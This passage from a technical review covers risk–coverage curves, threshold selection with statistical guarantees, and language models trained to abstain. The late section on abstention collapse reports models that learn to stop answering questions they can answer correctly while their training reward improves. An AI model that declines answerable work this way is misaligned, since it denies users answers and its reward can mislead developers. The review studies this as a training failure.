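Risk is the error rate that someone relying on an accepted answer faces. AURC averages it over all coverages, so it is the expected chance of an error when someone picks a coverage at random and then picks at random from the answers released there. That chance is higher for ordering C than for random scores. If a system is meant to release only its most confident answers, the metric should also penalise an error among those answers more than one near the bottom of the ranking, which the system would never release.

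This argument has a limit. If each answer released across all the coverages has one user, most users see a system operating at high coverage. The average risk across all users is then twice the AUGRC, so AUGRC can also be said to describe users of accepted answers. AURC is more suitable when low coverages are as likely in practice as high ones and the labels are reliable enough for errors among the few most confident answers to be meaningful.

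Researchers can also estimate AURC from modest samples and train networks to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual estimate is slightly biased in general, but that its error relative to the population value shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ as the sample grows. Franc and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler substitute that is easier to optimise, but Zhou and colleagues found that it was well below the true AURC and that doubling it usually gave too high a value.

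They then fine-tuned six image networks, using the AURC weights to decide how much each training example counted. On CIFAR-10, test AURC was about 5% to 13% lower than after fine-tuning with the standard loss. On CIFAR-100 it was about 1% to 5% lower, and for one network the reduction was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A lower AURC can come from better answers or a better ordering, so these figures don't show which improved. In principle, this gives AURC no advantage over AUGRC, which also gives each error a weight that depends on its rank, and AUGRC's weight can't grow without limit.

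Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) accept part of the criticism in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, a later paper that shares three authors with this work. They write that AURC gives extremely large weights to high-confidence cases, although the order of those cases often means little. They average risk only over thresholds in the low-confidence region, which stops the weight from growing above a chosen confidence level. They aim to train better-calibrated networks, so the paper neither defends AURC as an evaluation measure nor directly answers Traub and colleagues.

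The same restriction could improve evaluation. Averaging the risks only at coverages of 0.5 and above gives 0.159 for ordering A and 0.193 for ordering C, compared with an expected 0.300 for random scores. With this restriction, C is better than random, as it is by AUROC. Traub and colleagues also suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages don't matter.

The area under the curve cannot replace the risk at the coverage a user needs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, reports an experiment in which one policy had lower risk at coverages of 50% to 70% and the better area, but did worse at 80%. The paper notes this as an exception to its own statement that a policy with a low area is consistently safe at any coverage. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that even two identical curves can hide errors with very different consequences. *ShiftGuard*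 avoids relying on one number by reporting AURC, AUROC and the risk at four fixed coverages.

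## How is a threshold chosen, and how far can the measured curve be trusted?

A system in use needs one threshold, which corresponds to one point on the curve. Its owner can choose that point by assigning a penalty to each abstention, or by setting a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. All three methods rely on a curve measured on a limited number of cases, and the low-coverage end may be based on only a few dozen answers. Searching the curve for a good threshold also tends to select points where chance made the measured risk too low.

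### Three ways to state what the user wants

Franc and colleagues compare three versions of the problem:

- With a price for abstaining, each abstention has a fixed cost $d$, each error costs 1, and the aim is the lowest average cost. This is the version in Chow's 1970 paper.
- With a ceiling on risk, the system should answer as many cases as possible while keeping its risk at or below a limit.
- With a floor on coverage, the system should have the lowest possible risk while answering at least a given share of cases.

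Setting a penalty for abstention makes sense if the user can compare the harm of an error with the harm of an abstention. Often they can't, and Franc and colleagues note that the two may not have the same units. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where the harm of each handover is hard to quantify. Setting a ceiling on risk or a floor on coverage avoids the comparison.

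Franc and colleagues prove that one kind of rule is optimal for all three problems. The system answers when a case's conditional risk is below a cutoff, abstains when it is above, and answers with some fixed probability when it is exactly at the cutoff. Only the cutoff and that probability depend on which problem the user poses. Developers can therefore work on ordering cases by risk without knowing whether users will set a penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage.

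The table applies the rule to the earlier example, where half the cases are easy, with a 10% chance of error, and half are hard, with a 50% chance.

| Requirement | Easy cases answered | Hard cases answered | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each abstention costs 0.3 | All | None | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of at most 20% | All | One-third | 66.7% | 20% |
| Coverage of at least 70% | All | Two-fifths | 70% | 21.4% |

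In the last two rows, the system has to choose at random because it has no other way to pick out a third of the hard cases. The second row also shows that a ceiling limits only the average chance of error. The easy cases keep that average low enough for the system to answer some cases that have a 50% chance of error. A user who wants every answer to have at most a 20% chance of error should set a price of 0.2 instead.

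On a measured curve, risk can fall as coverage rises, which affects the choice of threshold. In ordering A (R R R R R W R R W W), risk jumps from zero to 1/6 at the sixth case and falls to 1/8 by the eighth. With a risk ceiling of 15%, the best choice is to answer eight cases, but a search that started at the lowest coverage and stopped at the first violation would select only five. With a coverage floor of 60%, the best choice is again eight cases, because the risk is lower at eight than at the required six.

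### The price and the slope

At coverage $c$, the average cost per case is the share of cases with wrong answers plus the price of the abstentions:

$$K(c) = G(c) + d\,(1-c)$$

Its slope is $G'(c) - d$, so the cost is lowest where

$$G'(c) = d$$

Since the slope $G'(c)$ is the marginal error rate, the system should keep lowering its threshold until the error rate on its next answers reaches $d$. Past that point, further answers have a higher average loss than abstentions.

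If the ordering has faults, the slope may pass through $d$ several times, and the evaluator must compare the costs at those points. On a graph, the evaluator can do this by raising a straight line of slope $d$ from below until it touches the generalised risk curve. For ordering A, the line touches the curve at five cases when $d$ is below 1/3 and at eight cases when $d$ is between 1/3 and 1. At exactly 1/3, the slope between those two points, it touches both.

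Terven and colleagues use the same trade-off in the form of a score. A right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong answer earns $-t$, and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

so answering is worthwhile when $p$ is above $t$. Averaged over all cases, the score is

$$c(1-r)(1-t) - c\,r\,t = c\,(1 - r - t)$$

The average score equals $1-t$ minus the average loss $K$ when the penalty for abstaining is $d = 1-t$, so the same point on the curve maximizes the score and minimizes $K$. The average score is positive only if the accuracy of the released answers is above $t$.

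| Cases answered in ordering A | Right | Wrong | Score at $t = 0.5$ | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | **0.125** |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | **0.30** | 0.100 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.20 | −0.050 |

The best choice is to answer eight cases when $t = 0.5$ and five when $t = 0.75$. At $t = 0.75$, answering every case is worse than always abstaining.

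Calibration doesn't affect the curve, but it does affect how the threshold is chosen. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the system can use $t$ itself as its threshold. Otherwise the evaluator has to find the best point on a measured curve and use the score at that point. Terven and colleagues fitted a calibration formula on 500 questions and released an answer only if its calibrated probability was above $t$. On the TriviaQA set of factual questions, their trained selector answered 30.9% of questions with a risk of 14.5%, while the simpler confidence filter answered 20.2% with a risk of 23.0%. These figures pool the results for $t = 0.65$ and $t = 0.85$. They warn that putting the pooled figures into $c(1-r-t)$ with the average $t$ would give the wrong score, because coverage and risk change with $t$.

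### Stating the penalty in the test

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing this rule into the instructions of ordinary language-model tests. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. Dividing the scores in the previous rule by $1-t$ gives exactly these values, so the break-even confidence is the same. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3.) At $t = 0$ mistakes cost nothing, as in an ordinary accuracy test.

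The proposal responds to how common tests treat abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its grading guide than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy-based evaluations reward unwarranted guessing.

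Some national exams in India, earlier versions of the American SAT, and earlier research on hallucination have all penalized wrong answers. The proposal would add these penalties to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, because those tests can easily outweigh a separate hallucination test. It would also tell the model what the penalty is. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better than a bold one when it is high and worse when it is low. If the penalty is stated, the same model could be best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers.

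The paper concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, which varies between applications and users. It accepts somewhat arbitrary values of $t$ in exchange for a rule that everyone can agree on. A stated penalty gives the model an incentive, but, as Terven and colleagues point out, it doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A low score could come from weak answers, poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, or a model that ranks its answers well but applies $t$ at the wrong point in the ranking.

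### How many answers a point rests on

Measured risk is less precise at low coverage because it is calculated from fewer answers. With 1,000 test cases, the point at 5% coverage uses only 50 answers. If none of them is wrong, the measured risk is zero, but a system with a true risk of 3% would get all 50 right about 22% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound to find how high the true risk could be. If $L$ of $k$ answers are wrong, the upper limit $b$ is the solution of

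$$\sum_{j=0}^{L}\binom{k}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{k-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of getting $L$ or fewer errors if the true risk is $b$. The limit is therefore the risk at which a sample this good would occur only a fraction $\delta$ of the time, where $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With no errors in 50 answers, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^{50} = 0.05$, which gives $b \approx 0.058$, so a perfect record is still compatible with a true risk of about 5.8%.

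| Coverage of 1,000 cases | Answers | Upper limit if none are wrong | Upper limit if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 5.8% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 200 | 1.5% | 14.2% |
| 80% | 800 | 0.4% | 11.9% |

When there are no errors, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly $3/k$.

Published operating points often rest on small samples. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. Raising the threshold lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% (18 wrong answers out of 191), at a coverage of 63.7%. With so few answers, the true risk could be as high as about 14%. The improvement is clearly real, but anyone who needed a risk below 10% couldn't rely on this result.

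### Tied scores, neighbouring points and the bootstrap

Tied scores leave gaps between the available operating points. Ties are likely when a language model reports its confidence as a round number. In Ortiz's test, the median reported confidence was 0.9 whether the model saw up to 18 frames of each video or only six, which is consistent with many answers sharing that value.

Franc and colleagues' rule fills such a gap by accepting each tied case with a fixed probability. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every case a random number in advance and uses it to break ties. On average, generalised risk then rises in a straight line across the tied group, with a slope equal to the group's error rate. Both methods make more coverage levels available, but neither makes the tied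 cases easier to tell apart.

Each point on the curve includes all the answers behind the points to its left, so neighbouring points are not independent measurements. If the error rate is the same at every confidence level, the correlation between the risks measured after $j$ answers and after $k > j$ answers is $\sqrt{j/k}$, which is 0.89 for 400 and 500 answers. An unlucky run of errors near the left can therefore raise a long stretch of the curve, and a smooth curve can still be imprecise. If one system beats another at ten neighbouring points, that is much weaker evidence than if it wins ten separate tests.

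The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty of a whole curve. The evaluator draws $n$ cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, then sorts them again and recomputes the curve. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the values at a given coverage form an approximate 95% interval. The same procedure gives an interval for the area under the curve.

When two systems answer the same questions, the bootstrap should use the same draws for both, so that the effect of drawing easy or hard questions largely cancels out. Terven and colleagues did this 10,000 times, redrawing both the questions and their three training runs. They had planned five comparisons, so they used a 99% interval for each, which keeps the chance of any false finding among the five to about 5%. They caution that three training runs give limited information about how much results vary between runs.

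The bootstrap works poorly where errors are rare. If the 100 most confident answers are all correct, almost every redrawn test will also show zero risk at 5% coverage. The interval then shrinks to a single point at zero, although the binomial limit for the 50 answers at that coverage is 5.8%. The binomial limit is safer at the left end of the curve.

Both methods assume that the cases are independent. Ten questions about the same document may all fail together, in which case they carry less information than ten unrelated questions. Redrawing whole documents instead of single questions would account for this.

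### Choosing and reporting on the same data

The binomial limit holds if the evaluator fixes the threshold in advance or chooses it from the scores alone, for example by accepting the 50 highest. It can fail if the evaluator looks at the errors before choosing the threshold.

Suppose a confidence score is useless, and every answer has a 12% chance of being wrong whatever its score. An evaluator wants a risk of at most 10% and picks the largest coverage at which the measured risk meets that target. In 88% of tests the most confident answer is right, so at least one point on the curve qualifies. The measured risk there is at most 10% by construction, but the true risk is 12% at every threshold. Requiring at least 100 answers doesn't remove the problem, because the 100 most confident answers contain ten or fewer errors in about a third of tests.

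Wang and colleagues show that a small safety margin isn't enough to prevent this. An earlier method picks the largest coverage at which the number of errors plus one is no more than the target risk times the number of answers. They construct an exact example in which the risk on the underlying population still exceeds the target under this rule. Measured risk moves both up and down as coverage grows, so the search can stop at a point where the measured risk is low only by chance.

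The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure its risk on another. The measured risk is then unbiased because the second part played no role in the choice. But splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step. If an evaluator halves a test of 1,000 cases, 5% coverage rests on 25 answers, and even if all 25 are correct, the result is consistent with a true risk as high as 11.3%. Splitting also doesn't ensure that the chosen threshold meets the target, since the risk measured on the second part may be above it.

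### Guaranteeing a ceiling

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, builds the sampling error into the choice. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk $r^*$, an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, and $m$ marked cases that played no part in training. The method then works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle case, so that the system answers about half of them.
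3. Count the errors among the answered cases and compute the binomial limit $b$, using $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to halfway through the cases still declined. If not, raise it to halfway through the cases still answered.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, halving the remaining range each time, for $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds in all.
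6. Return the last threshold together with its limit.

The division in step 3 corrects for testing several thresholds. With 5,000 cases, the search takes 13 rounds. If each limit has a chance of at most $\delta/13$ of being too low, the chance that any of them is too low is at most $\delta$. The last limit therefore holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, even though the search used the errors to find it. The guarantee applies to the returned limit, so the user still has to check that this limit is below the target. If the confidence score is poor, the limit may be far above the target.

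High confidence takes a lot of data. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 13 rounds, guaranteeing a risk below 1% takes at least 943 error-free answers. At 95% confidence with a threshold fixed in advance, 299 error-free answers would be enough.

The published argument has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed beforehand, although after the first round each threshold depends on the errors already counted. Dividing $\delta$ by $m$ instead of by the number of rounds would close the gap, because it covers every threshold the search could reach. The minimum in the last example would then rise from 943 answers to 1,535.

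Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 photographs to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to check it. For a target of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the second set with a risk of 0.92%. The risk on the second set was also below the limit the method returned for each of the five other targets, from 2% to 6%.

However, the limits the paper reports look too low for its stated $\delta$ of 0.001. For the 1% target, the system answered 78.2% of the first set with a risk of 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,911 answers. The binomial equation gives a limit of about 1.5% for these counts, but the reported limit is 0.99%. If the true risk were 0.99%, a sample with 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time. The experiment shows that the chosen thresholds worked on this dataset, but it doesn't support the claimed 99.9% confidence.

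### A check on mass spectra

In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) applied the method to systems that identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. For each spectrum, the system ranks up to 256 candidate molecules. They counted an answer as right under a strict standard if the true molecule ranked first, and under a looser one if it ranked in the top 20. Their stronger model met the strict standard for 17.4% of spectra and the looser one for 57.0%.

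They set the threshold on one half of 17,556 test spectra, with $\delta = 0.001$, and measured coverage and risk on the other half.

| Target risk | Coverage, ranked first | Risk, ranked first | Coverage, top 20 | Risk, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None found | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 32.7% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
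| 50% | 18.3% | 47.6% | 99.97% | 42.8% |

The measured risk was below the target in every case. The guarantee requires this margin, which is largest when the system answers few spectra. At a 10% target under the looser standard, the system answered about 1,360 spectra. At that number, the binomial limit stays below 10% only if no more than about 7% of the answers are wrong, which is consistent with the measured 6.7%. At a 15% target under the strict standard, the system answered only about 160 spectra, and the measured risk was less than half the target. For a 10% target under the strict standard, the method found no threshold it could guarantee. Jürgens and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since most of the model's first choices are wrong.

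This check is weaker evidence than it would be if the rows were independent. All the thresholds come from the same half of the data, so the rows tend to succeed or fail together, and one split can't confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand. The test set also has about six spectra for each molecule. Unless all the spectra of a molecule went into the same half, the second half contained many molecules that were also used to set the threshold. Even if each molecule's spectra stayed together, the binomial limit assumes independent spectra, which spectra of the same molecule are not.

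Repeating the whole procedure is a better test of a probabilistic guarantee. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports such a test for long answers by language models. Its method is designed to keep the risk within a small tolerance of the target, with high probability. Over 100 repetitions, each with a new sample for setting the threshold, the risk was consistently close to the target. It may sometimes have been slightly above the target, which the tolerance allows.

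Wang and colleagues instead control the risk averaged over repeated choices of the threshold, so the risk at one threshold may exceed the target if the risk at others falls below it. Their method starts from a cautious threshold that is known to be safe and limits how many more cases the search may add. Suppose the cautious threshold accepts 400 of 1,000 cases with a risk of 5%, and the target is 10%. Those 400 answers contain 20 errors and the target allows 40, so the system could make 20 more. Each added case uses up at most 0.9 of an error, because a wrong answer adds one error but also raises the number allowed by 0.1. That permits about 22 more cases, which their formula reduces to 20 to allow for the chance that the cautious threshold looks unsafe in the sample. The search may therefore raise coverage only from about 40% to 42%, even if the confidence score orders the next hundred cases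 perfectly.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample, and both apply to the answered cases as a whole, not to each group within them.

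## What can be read from a language model that decides for itself when to decline?

When a language model itself writes "I don't know" because of its training or instructions, its responses give one operating point, which doesn't show how the risk would change if the model answered more or fewer questions. If the model instead answers every question and an outside rule withholds the answers with low confidence scores, the results give a whole risk–coverage curve.

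### A curve from self-checking

An outside rule can use a score from the answering model. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). In a second prompt, Phalod asked the same model whether that answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False" as the confidence score.

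Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model got 39.8% of the ARC-Challenge science questions wrong at full coverage. The table compares three scores for the model.

| Confidence score | How the model chose its answers | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Highest average | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| Self-check | Highest average | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| Total log-probability | Highest total | 23.5% | 14.8% |

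The first two rows are rankings of the same answers, so the self-check's risk is lower only because it orders them better. By the counting identity, 91% of the answers withheld by the self-check at 80% coverage were wrong, compared with 51% for the average log-probability. Perfect ordering would have given a risk of 24.8% at that coverage, only about two points lower than the self-check's.

The third row uses a different set of answers. Its risk of 23.5% is lower than any ordering of the first set could reach at 80% coverage, so the second set must contain fewer errors. At 50% coverage, the self-check still had the lower risk, even though its set contained more errors.

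Self-checking was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced risk at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while the total log-probability reduced it to 37.5%. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the AUROC of correctness fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so the self-check ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for free-form answers or larger models.

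### Comparing one point with a curve

Zhang and colleagues compared outside filters at matched coverage with TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and an abstention normally earns 0.

They used TruthRL to train three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) separately on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). For each of the nine combinations, they measured the trained model's coverage and risk on test questions. They then made the same starting model, without TruthRL training, answer every question, and set a filter's threshold to match the trained model's coverage.

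One filter, based on semantic entropy, generates ten more answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning, and gives low confidence when the answers fall into many groups. At matched coverage, the average risk was 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% for this filter.

TruthRL's lower risk could come from better choices about what to decline, or from answering more questions correctly, since training also changed its answers.

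### Splitting the risk into answering and distinguishing

Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects by following each question from the starting model to the final system. Suppose that, among the questions the final system answers, $F$ changed from wrong to right and $B$ changed from right to wrong. Let $D$ be the number of declined questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. The final number of errors is then

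$$ncr = nr_0 - (F-B) - D$$

where $r_0$ is the starting model's full-coverage error rate. Dividing by $nc$ gives

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - \underbrace{\frac{F-B}{nc}}_{\text{answering ability}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,\underbrace{\frac{D}{n(1-c)}}_{\text{distinguishing ability}}$$

A filter leaves the answers unchanged, so its answering ability is zero and its distinguishing ability is the share $w$ from the counting identity. At the same coverage, both systems have the same $r_0/c$ and $(1-c)/c$, so any difference in risk must come from answering or distinguishing.

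The results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, scaled to 1,000 questions, show how the split works.

| | TruthRL | Semantic entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 727 | 727 |
| Errors by the starting model | 398 | 398 |
| Errors avoided by declining | 235 | 237 |
| Net errors corrected by changed answers | 45 | 0 |
| Errors remaining | 118 | 161 |
| Risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

Both systems declined 273 questions and avoided almost the same number of errors by doing so. TruthRL's lower risk came from the 45 errors that training corrected.

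The same pattern holds on average across all nine combinations. Distinguishing ability averaged 84.29% for TruthRL and 84.64% for filtering by semantic entropy, which scored higher in six of the nine. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every combination and averaged 5.07%.

As a filter, a self-check like Phalod's averaged 74.84% in distinguishing ability. The model's own probability scored 59%, as noted earlier, only slightly better than the roughly 55% expected from random abstention. A trained model can therefore look much better at abstaining if the evaluator compares it only with a weak filter.

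A small difference in distinguishing ability can produce a larger difference in risk, because the formula multiplies distinguishing ability by $(1-c)/c$, which is about 4 at 20% coverage. After TruthRL training, Qwen3-8B answered 20% of PopQA, and its distinguishing ability was 89.0%, one point below the filter's. That difference added about four points to its risk. Training had improved its answering ability by 1.2 points, but its risk was still higher than the filter's, at 31.5% against 28.5%.

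The split also measures distinguishing ability against the starting model's answers. If the model learned the answer to a question during training but still declines it, that abstention counts as a success because the starting model was wrong. The 84.29% therefore doesn't show how well TruthRL separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring that would require making the trained model answer every question.

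### Training can move the right end

The counting identity requires the $r_0$ of the model that is abstaining, and training had changed TruthRL's $r_0$. In the TriviaQA example, using the starting model's $r_0$ instead would give 398 − 118 = 280 withheld errors. But TruthRL declined only 273 questions, so $w$ would be 103%, which is impossible.

Training a model to decide when to decline can also make it worse at solving problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Models fine-tuned on the decision labels alone kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance on maths and 19.9% on science, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept about 100%. Because training could change what a model was able to solve, Yang and colleagues retested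 each model afterwards and judged its decisions against the new results.

A model can attempt about the right number of problems without choosing the right ones. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the maths problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, compared with the 81.8% that would have been correct if it had attempted every problem.

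To test whether abstention training was worthwhile, Zhang and colleagues trained the starting models only to answer correctly, then filtered their answers with a simple classifier that used each model's internal activity to predict whether an answer was right. At matched coverage, this combination's risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.30 points higher on average. The evidence for lower risk is therefore mixed, but the filtered model has an adjustable threshold, which TruthRL lacks.

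Adding a filter to TruthRL recovers the part of the curve below the coverage TruthRL reaches without one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the partial curve largely overlapped the accuracy-trained model's curve. On the other two question sets, filtered TruthRL was sometimes better than the accuracy-trained model at low coverage and worse near TruthRL's unfiltered coverage.

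### Coverage barely follows the reward

In principle, a developer could produce several operating points by training several models with different rewards for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns $a$, an answer is worth giving when its probability of being right is above $(1+a)/2$, so raising $a$ should reduce coverage. However, coverage hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three values of $a$.

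| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 20.1% | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 19.0% | 45.5% |

In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where coverage rose as abstention became more rewarding, when it should have fallen.

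In a wider test on Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered nearly everything when abstentions and wrong answers both earned −1. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 sharply reduced coverage, although the break-even probability was still only 5%. Further increases had little effect.

The training algorithm probably explains part of this. It generates five responses to each question and rescales each reward by subtracting the average of the five and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose four responses are wrong, earning −1 each, and one is an abstention. If the abstention earns −0.9, it is 0.08 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.04, so its rescaled reward is 2. If it earns 0, it is 0.8 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.4, so its rescaled reward is again 2. The size of the abstention reward affects training only when the five responses include right answers, wrong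 answers and abstentions.

Terven and colleagues tried to get several operating points another way, by stating the required confidence threshold in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-14B with three thresholds and compared a reward that followed the stated threshold with one that always used the same penalty. Neither this change nor the other two they tested in reinforcement learning produced a consistent gain.

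### When training stops a model from answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe a more severe failure, in which a model stops answering even the questions it can get right. They study a reward of 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward is

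$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q)$$

A model that follows this rule perfectly answers whenever $q$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Training instead adjusts the model in small steps. Let $v$ be the model's internal tendency to answer, so that it answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, whose tendency was $v_0$. The combined push on $v$ is

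$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m(q) - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore has almost nothing pulling it back.

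This would do little harm if each question had its own $v$. Training would then push the model to answer questions with a positive $m(q)$ and decline the others. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so penalties on hard questions can also make it decline easy ones. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, the collapse also requires that answering every question would lose points on average.

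An experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions that met the condition. The first token of each response had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

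The average reward improves during such a collapse, rising from a negative value towards the zero that a model gets for always abstaining. A developer who watched only the reward could mistake this for progress. The resulting operating point also does not show that the model lacks knowledge. Only forcing the model to answer revealed that it could still answer correctly.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model almost stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Its final median was 1.0, but its mean was only 0.65.

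Zhang and colleagues connect their narrow range of coverages with this collapse, but the two results differ. Their figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B initially got about 33% of Natural Questions and 20% of PopQA right, so answering everything would have lost points on average. Yet after hundreds of training steps, the TruthRL models still answered 51% and 20% of the questions. The forced choice at the first token may make a full collapse more likely, but Che and colleagues haven't tested refusals in free text.

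One remedy is to train the model to answer every question, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. The system then releases only the answers whose confidence meets a threshold. Varying the threshold also gives evaluators a whole risk–coverage curve.

### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues try to measure discrimination from a single operating point. They define the Refusal Index as the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

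An ordinary test doesn't reveal these probabilities, because the model responds to each question only once. Pan and colleagues use the two passes described earlier to sort the questions by whether the model declined them and whether its answer was wrong. In the 1,000-question example, the model gave 70 wrong answers and declined 300 questions, 230 of which it would have got wrong.

The index comes from this two-by-two table in four steps:

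1. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance to answer and one for the question's difficulty, and that both follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$.
2. Assume that the model declines the 30% of questions with the highest reluctance and gets the 30% with the highest difficulty wrong. These shares match the table.
3. Find the $\rho$ that gives the observed overlap. If the scores were unrelated, 9% of the questions would be both declined and wrong. The actual share is 23%, which requires a $\rho$ of about 0.87.
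4. Convert $\rho$ to a rank correlation with the formula $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$, which gives a Refusal Index of about 0.86.

The assumption in the first step is called a Gaussian copula. It relates the ranks of two quantities in the same way as the ranks of two correlated normal variables, whatever the distribution of each quantity.

For the same answers at the same coverage, the index ranks systems in the same order as $w$ does. The index is also meant to make systems comparable at different coverages, but this depends on the copula used to fill in the missing curve. In the example, the copula gives a risk of about 3% at 50% coverage. The measured point alone is consistent with any risk from 0% to 14%, because the 500 most trusted answers could include none of the 70 errors or all of them.

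### Do the assumptions hold?

Pan and colleagues compared the Gaussian copula with three other copulas on the SimpleQA factual questions and found that it fitted best on average. This test is weak because a two-by-two table has only one free number once the totals for declined and wrong questions are fixed, and a Gaussian copula can always match that number if $\rho$ is adjusted. The other three can also match any table in which declined questions are more often wrong, so the reported differences probably reflect the fitting procedure.

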